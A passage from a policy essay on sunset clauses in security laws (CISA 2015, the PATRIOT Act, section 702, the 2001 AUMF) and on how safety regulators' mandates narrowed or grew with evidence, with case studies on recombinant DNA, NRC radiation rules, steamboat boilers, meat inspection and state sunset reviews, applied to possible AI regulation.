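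The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that private exchange of threat information and the market for some security services "may collapse" without the act. Nothing like that happened during the six-week first lapse. The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) reports that a month into the lapse, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency said sharing was "holding steady", although he still wanted a ten-year renewal. The security company Halcyon told MeriTalk that it would keep operating as if the protections were in place because it expected Congress to restore them.

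Company lawyers were more worried, and in Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* they describe a chilling effect as executives reconsidered what to disclose. Both accounts can be true, since a company can keep sending routine data while holding back a report that might embarrass it. No one published figures on how much information companies withheld.

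Halcyon's reasoning also limits what anyone can learn from a short lapse. Companies behaved as if the law would return, and it did. They might become more cautious if they thought it had lapsed permanently.

The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026. About 35 business groups support a House plan to extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The main obstacle is again Senator Paul, who now chairs the committee responsible. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will accept a long renewal only if it includes a free speech provision that stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post.

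The uncertainty also affects newer programs. Gold Eagle is a Treasury Department clearinghouse that helps companies and agencies use AI to find and fix software flaws. Industry groups say it depends on the act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

### A power without a date

Congress passed the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force three days after the September 11 attacks, with one vote against in the House and none in the Senate. The 60-word authorization let the president use force against those who had planned or aided the attacks, or sheltered the people responsible, and it had no expiry date.

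Presidents read the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force to include "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that isn't in the text. In 2014 President Obama used it against the Islamic State, a group that al-Qaeda had publicly disowned that year. By 2016, congressional researchers had counted 37 occasions when a president had cited it for military action, detention or related operations, in 14 countries.

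Obama asked Congress in 2015 for a separate authorization against the Islamic State that would have expired after three years. Congress never voted on it, and the fighting could continue because the earlier authorization had no expiry date.

As section 215 shows, an expiry date would not have stopped the new interpretation, but it would have forced members to vote on a war against a group that did not exist under that name in 2001. They might well have approved it, since many supported the campaign, but they would have had to name the enemies and countries.

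### Research on temporary laws

Jacob Gersen, a legal scholar, made the main theoretical case for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Lawmakers know little about a new danger when it appears and may overreact, so Gersen favored a presumption for temporary laws, which lawmakers must reconsider once they know more. The article uses political theory and historical examples to explain why Congress could learn from a deadline, but it does not measure how often Congress does.

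Emily Berman's *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) found little of the careful reassessment that the PATRIOT Act's sunset clauses were supposed to bring. John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) took a comparative approach and was less dismissive of such clauses.

Expiry dates have had mixed results in other countries. Britain passed a temporary terrorism law in 1974 after bombings in Birmingham, and Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for a quarter of a century until it passed permanent powers. In Canada, two powers from 2001 expired in 2007 when the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them. Police had never used one, which let them arrest people to prevent an attack, and prosecutors had barely tried to use the other, which let judges compel witnesses to answer questions. Parliament brought both back in 2013, with a new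 expiry date.

The Canadian case supports Gersen's argument, since legislators dropped powers that nobody had needed. It also suggests that a power is easiest to end before an agency comes to rely on it.

Sofia Ranchordás and Antonios Kouroutakis ask instead whether temporary laws are good for constitutional government. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Ranchordás compared the United States, Germany and the Netherlands and argued that such laws can respect legal certainty if legislators plan the evaluation in advance. In *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), Kouroutakis drew on centuries of British practice and valued sunset clauses mainly as a way for Parliament to keep control over the executive. On his view, a renewal vote can be worthwhile even if it always passes. The phone records program is a problem for this view, because a vote gives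 a legislature little control over a power if most members don't know what it is.

There seems to be no full count of how often legislatures renew security powers. The dates of three American laws give a rough idea.

| Power | Deadlines reached | Extended in time | Lapsed, then revived | Lapsed and not revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act sections on roving wiretaps and business records | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
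| Section 702 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 15 | 4 | 2 |

Congress extended the power in time at 71 percent of these deadlines, or 90 percent counting later revivals. The 2024 lapse of section 702 hardly counts, because the Senate missed the midnight deadline only narrowly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The percentages overstate how often Congress made a considered choice, since 10 of the 15 extensions lasted less than a year and mostly postponed the debate. The table omits chemical-plant security because many of its extensions were part of yearly funding laws.

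Congress met all seven PATRIOT Act deadlines up to 2011, but five of the six lapses in the table have happened since the start of 2020.

### Would AI powers survive as easily?

Surveillance powers have strong supporters inside government. Intelligence officials can describe plots they stopped, sometimes in classified briefings, and they say more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence report draws on section 702. A legislator who votes against renewal risks blame for the next attack. An AI regulator would have a harder case, because it could list the weaknesses auditors found but could rarely prove that correcting them had prevented a disaster.

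An AI developer also has more to gain from a lapse than a phone company does. Complying with section 702 causes a phone company some expense and embarrassment but does not restrict what it sells. An AI developer may have to pay auditors every year and might lose a product to an emergency order. The chemical and cyber programs lapsed even though the affected companies wanted to keep them, because one senator could force a long fight over floor time. Renewal would be even easier to block for a law with wealthy opponents.

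Letting an audit rule expire would probably also do more damage than the lapse of the cyber information-sharing law did. Companies kept sharing threat data because it was useful to them and they expected the law to return. A developer has less reason to keep paying for an audit once the legal duty ends, especially if its competitors stop.

If a serious AI attack happened shortly before a deadline, Congress might renew and widen the law as hurriedly as it passed the PATRIOT Act, rather than let it lapse. The law is most likely to lapse in quiet years, even though the quiet may be a sign that the safety rule is working.

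Secrecy is a smaller problem in AI law, at least for the strongest powers. People whose phone records the NSA collected did not know about the collection and could not sue for years. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would receive any emergency order against its model and could challenge the government's reading of the law in court. Officials could still reinterpret the law in ways no developer would contest, such as by reading an incident-reporting duty so narrowly that serious failures went unreported. Congress could guard against both kinds of reinterpretation by requiring the regulator to publish its legal interpretations well before any renewal vote.

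If Congress put an expiry date on an AI law, it could copy the transition rule in section 702. A suspension order in force on the last day would run to the end of its 90 days, and auditors would finish the reports they had begun. A dangerous model would then not go back on sale overnight because a fight over an unrelated nominee had delayed renewal. But the rule would also make a missed deadline less alarming, and the six months since June 2026 suggest that Congress takes longer to act when nothing stops on the day a law expires.

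## How the scope of safety regulators has changed with evidence

Intelligence agencies can rarely prove how many attacks a surveillance power prevented, so Congress votes on whether to renew it knowing little about the danger. Some safety regulators have had better evidence, because scientists could measure the harm that worried lawmakers. Their histories show whether a mandate narrows when a danger turns out to be smaller than feared.

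### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Nobody had seen this happen or tested whether it could.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers to postpone the most worrying recombinant DNA experiments, and most did. In February 1975 about 140 people, mainly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, issued its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* on June 23, 1976. The guidelines governed only research that NIH supported.

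The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory following good practice, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. They also counted biological containment as a safeguard, which meant using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For example, one strain of the bacterium *E. coli* needed a chemical that the human gut does not supply. NIH banned a few kinds of experiment, including any release of altered organisms into the environment.

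In 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, lacked several traits it would need to cause an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then led a direct test of the tumor-virus fear. They put the genes of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. Some purified DNA with two joined copies of the viral genes did infect mice, so the test did not show that every possible construction was safe, but this DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself.

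NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines in steps. In December 1978, after a long struggle, it exempted some experiments and lowered the containment levels for many others. In January 1980 it lowered physical containment for some work with K-12, a strain that about 80 percent of all studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). It relaxed the rules again in April 1982 but kept them mandatory for the researchers it funded.

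### Why the guidelines could shrink

NIH could change its guidelines without a vote in Congress. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) discussed each proposal and any public comments in an open session, and the director then decided. After the 1978 revision, the agency changed the guidelines about every three months.

Members of Congress had proposed bills to extend the rules to private industry, but none became law. A statute might have adapted just as quickly if it gave an agency enough discretion, but it would not have if it fixed the details. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, written with heavy steam engines in mind, set a speed limit of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. The same law applied to much lighter motor cars when they appeared, and Parliament did not exempt them until 1896.

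The containment levels also made the rules easier to relax, because NIH could move a class of experiments from P3 to P2 and watch what happened instead of abolishing a rule. Researchers could also test for the feared harm in a small number of mice.

The agency also had its own interest in relaxing the rules, because it funded the research it was regulating and wanted it to succeed, so critics had grounds to distrust its judgment. No known epidemic has come from recombinant bacteria in the half-century since, which is better evidence that the judgment was right.

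A funding agency can enforce guidelines of this kind only on researchers who depend on its grants. Private companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. In 1980, a US researcher carried out the first gene-transfer experiments on people, in Italy and Israel. NIH then barred him from its funding, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014).

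### The committee's second job

While its laboratory rules shrank, the RAC began reviewing trials of human gene therapy. A presidential commission had said in 1982 that proposals for such therapy needed public scrutiny, and the committee had more experience with recombinant DNA than anyone else. NIH had created the committee out of concern about epidemics, but it now also had to consider harm to patients in trials.

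By the mid-1990s this work overlapped with that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has statutory power to approve such trials. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) set out a plan to abolish the committee and leave approval to the FDA. After objections, NIH kept the committee for public discussion and gave up its own power of approval in 1997.

Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH reviewed trials that used the same type of virus and found 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had reported only 39 promptly. NIH tightened its reporting rules but did not take back the power to approve trials, which it had recently given up.

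In 2014 the Institute of Medicine recommended that the committee review only exceptional proposals. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials, renamed it and gave it a broader advisory task. The FDA still had to approve each trial, and local biosafety committees still reviewed the work. This second narrowing was partly meant to reduce duplication, so it is weaker evidence of how dangerous the trials were.

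In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily. Rowe and Martin's earlier mouse experiments had tested weakened bacteria, so their results did not apply to engineered viruses.

### Radiation without a safe dose

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States and sets radiation standards for other users of radioactive material, though most states now license those users themselves. Its rules rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small the dose is:

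extra risk = slope × dose

A common estimate of the slope is 5 extra cancer deaths per 10,000 people for each rem, a unit of radiation dose. If 100,000 people each received 1 rem, the model predicts 50 extra deaths. According to a figure the NRC cites, 20 percent of Americans will die of solid cancers anyway, which is 20,000 people in a group that size. Chance alone could move that number up or down by about 250. To reliably detect an increase as small as the predicted one, a study would need roughly 10 million exposed people and 10 million otherwise similar people who were not exposed.

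The linear no-threshold model assumes that any dose of radiation adds some cancer risk. The evidence for it comes mostly from people exposed to relatively high doses, such as atomic bomb survivors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the model as a matter of policy in 1991 because it had no convincing evidence of a dose below which radiation was harmless.

The model leads to two kinds of rule. Dose limits cap exposure at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. Below those limits, companies must still keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). International advisers used the phrase "as low as practicable" in 1959 and later emphasized what was reasonable.

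### The complaint that ALARA never stops

If every dose of radiation carries some risk, every reduction has some benefit, so an inspector can always ask for another. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the engineer Jack Devanney argued that regulators treat a measure as reasonable if the plant can afford it, so any cost advantage that nuclear power gains will be spent on more protection.

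The NRC now accepts part of this complaint. In its July 2026 proposal to change the rules, it wrote that companies and inspectors had often applied the standards "without a reasonable stopping point". It found that the amounts companies are willing to spend to avoid radiation vary widely and generally exceed its benchmark of about $5,200 for each rem that one person avoids. If a company paid $500,000 for a shield that spared its workers a total of 10 rem, it would be spending $50,000 per rem, nearly ten times the benchmark.

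Five years earlier, in 2021, the NRC had defended ALARA when it rejected requests from three petitioners to abandon the no-threshold model. It explained that a company complies by taking reasonable measures and does not have to reach the lowest possible dose. The NRC says this description is still correct and that the problem is how people apply it. It changed its emphasis after an order from the president, which is a reason for some caution about its newer account.

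The formal limits on radiation doses did not tighten over these decades, and the pressure to reduce doses came through a loosely worded duty instead. In 1991 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its limit for workers at 5 rem a year, although the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, was recommending an average of 2. In 2012 the commissioners refused to let their staff prepare a lower limit, and in 2016 the agency dropped its attempt to revise the rules. It has also kept the limit for the lens of the eye at 15 rem a year, despite growing evidence that cataracts form at lower doses than scientists once thought.

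The NRC expects its proposal to save the whole industry about $9.53 million a year. If all of that went to the country's 95 or so power reactors, each would save about $100,000, which is too little to explain why a new reactor costs billions. But the estimate leaves out savings that the agency could not quantify, and existing plants have already paid for their shielding, so a company designing a new reactor might save much more.

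### What the 2025 order has changed

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits below which it would treat radiation as safe. The NRC considered such limits and rejected them. It found no scientific consensus on a dose too low to cause cancer, and cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well under the 5 rem a worker may receive in a year.

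The proposal keeps the model and the basic dose limits but replaces ALARA with a "graded approach", under which set dose levels trigger set precautions. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within a cap, and companies could apply for higher public limits case by case. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, current licensees would already comply and could keep their existing programs.

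KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that parts of the proposal, especially on radioactive emissions, could raise the doses that people may lawfully receive. The Union also objects in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the NRC confirmed the science behind ALARA while abandoning the principle.

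Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) notes that little new scientific evidence had appeared since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's earlier review, which ended in 2021. The president's energy policy, however, had changed. The proposal itself cites an energy emergency and global competition in artificial intelligence as reasons for urgency.

As of December 2026, the NRC's licensees must still follow ALARA. The agency had planned to finish the rule by November 23, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the reforms, lists the completion date as February 17, 2027. The American Institute of Physics reports that the Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA for its own reactors and those of its contractors outside the national laboratories.

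The NRC has moved faster on procedure:

- In October it finished a rule that lets applicants for commercial licenses reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* adds that the agency is losing experienced staff.
- The same month it published rules to let people hold larger quantities of some radioactive materials without a specific license, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026).
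- In November it set strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings. These apply to cases that it announces from December 3, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains.
- Several older regulations will expire on January 8, 2027, under conditional sunset dates that Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) describes. The NRC can extend a rule if it finds good reason.

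Another November rule narrows the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's outside panel of safety experts. The rule takes effect in February unless the agency receives significant objections. The committee would no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years or have the right to an answer within 90 days when it recommends a new rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). In 1978, by contrast, NIH added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them from outside biology, as it relaxed its rules. An agency that cuts both its precautions and its sources of advice will find it harder to notice if it has removed too many precautions.

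### Steam boilers

Congress regulated steamboat safety only after observed harm. After a boiler explosion on the *Aetna* in New York harbor in 1824, the House investigated but passed no law. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress then required boats to pass an inspection. The act did not define a safe boiler, so the inspectors, who were appointed by local judges, applied their own standards.

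The Patent Office later counted 233 steamboat explosions from 1816 to 1848, with about 2,560 deaths, or nearly 80 a year. Congress passed an effective law only in 1852, a month after the *Henry Clay* caught fire near New York and at least 70 people died. The law required inspectors to test boilers under pressure and engineers and pilots to hold licenses. At the average rate, explosions would have killed about 2,200 people in the 28 years between the *Aetna* explosion and that law. Good rules would not have saved all of them, but engineers in the 1830s could have used the methods in the 1852 act.

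Congress kept expanding the mandate of steamboat regulators. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed an estimated 1,700 people, although the law already forbade such a defect. In 1871 Congress created a central inspection service, which also licensed ships' masters and could limit passenger numbers.

The federal law did not cover boilers on land. In 1905 one exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, and the state responded with its own boiler rules two years later. Engineers had known for decades that a boiler could explode in a factory as easily as on a river, but the federal mandate covered only the kind of accident that had already made the news.

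### Meat inspection

Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in 1906, months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filth in Chicago's packing plants. Nobody had a reliable count of deaths from bad meat, so the harm caused by the delay in regulating is unknown. Unlike most regulators, federal meat inspectors won the support of the largest companies they regulated, because inspection restored customers' confidence and taxpayers paid for it.

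Congress extended the Department of Agriculture's meat inspections to poultry in 1957 and to meat sold within a single state in 1967. In 2008 it added catfish, which the FDA already inspected along with other fish. American catfish farmers, who faced competition from Vietnam, had wanted the change. The Government Accountability Office found little evidence of danger and urged Congress to undo the change because it duplicated the FDA's work.

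The agency has also widened its mandate by reinterpreting the law. Its inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. In 1982 investigators traced an outbreak of severe illness to hamburgers carrying a strain of *E. coli* called O157:H7. The Department of Agriculture took decisive action only after undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children in 1993. In 1994 it declared that ground beef containing the strain was "adulterated", a word already in the law, and a court let the decision stand.

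In 2001, however, federal judges ruled that the department could not shut a plant merely because its ground beef failed tests for salmonella, which might have been in the meat when it arrived. Both cases depended on the meaning of one old word. Its open definition let the department respond to a danger that nobody knew about in 1906, but judges decided how far the department could go.

### State sunset reviews

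In 1976 Colorado became the first state to make a class of agencies expire unless legislators renewed them. Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, had promoted the idea. Texas followed in 1977, and 36 states had some version of it by 1981.

Texas normally reviews each state agency every 12 years. The agency first evaluates itself, and then the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission investigate whether the state still needs it, how well it works and whether it duplicates another agency. The commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, holds hearings and votes on recommendations. The legislature must then pass a bill to keep the agency, usually with changes. If no bill passes, the agency has a year to close.

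Texas has abolished more than 80 agencies in this way. A little under half closed, and the rest passed their work to other agencies. The commission itself estimates that its recommendations have saved or earned the state about $1 billion since the early 1980s, though some of the changes might have happened without a deadline.

In its first round of reviews, Colorado examined 13 agencies and closed three small ones, including its boxing commission. The reviews cost far more than the three closed agencies spent in a year.

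Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the states' experience, found that about a third of the 36 states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of legislators' and officials' time, many lobbyists tried to protect the boards that licensed their own professions, and few large agencies closed. Kearney found that the reviews did more to improve the surviving agencies than to save money by closing others. No study has compared similar states with and without reviews well enough to measure the effect on public safety.

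Colorado later reversed two of its closures. It revived its boxing commission in 2000, after a federal law required supervision of professional fights. It had also stopped licensing funeral directors in the early 1980s, and for years it was the only state without such a system. Forty quiet years made the regulator seem unnecessary, but in 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies in a funeral home's building in Penrose, and legislators brought licensing back the following year. A license might not have stopped that owner, but routine inspections would have had a good chance of finding the bodies sooner.

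Politicians can also use an expiry date as leverage in an unrelated dispute. In 2017 Texas legislators let the regular session end without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, because the lieutenant governor wanted a special session on other bills, including one on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and the legislature renewed the board.

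### What went with narrowing and with growth

| Mandate | Evidence about the harm | What happened to its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in laboratories | Tests found less danger than people had feared | Narrowed within six years |
| RAC review of gene therapy | Some serious harm, but the FDA covered the same trials | Grew, then ended |
| Low doses of radiation | Too small to measure | Limits held while practice tightened; the NRC now proposes to narrow the duty |
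| Steamboat boilers | Repeated disasters | Grew |
| Meat | Repeated outbreaks, though not for catfish | Grew |

Evidence narrowed regulators' mandates most when researchers could test the feared harm quickly and officials could act on the results without a new law. Both conditions held for the laboratory guidelines, and NIH could also lower their containment levels one at a time. The NRC can also change its rules without Congress, but it kept ALARA for decades because no experiment could settle whether low doses of radiation were harmless. When it finally acted, it was on a president's instructions.

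Safety regulators' mandates usually grew after highly visible disasters. They grew more easily when the law contained a flexible word such as "adulterated", or when an industry stood to gain. Neither condition has much to do with whether the harm originally feared was only a possibility. The mandates over boilers and meat, which began with observed problems, grew more than the one over recombinant DNA, which began with an argument about possible harm.

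As with recombinant DNA, researchers can test some of the feared harms of AI. The 2025 trial tested one kind of model by giving novices laboratory tasks, roughly as the mouse experiments tested K-12. NIH could rely on the mouse results for years because K-12 remained the same strain, but a trial of an AI model goes out of date when the next model appears.

This section's conclusions rest on five mandates, all American, that writers on regulation return to because they make good stories. Only the recombinant DNA mandate clearly narrowed because of evidence about the danger. That case combined a cheap test, flexible rules and a regulator that wanted the research to go ahead, so nobody can tell which mattered most.
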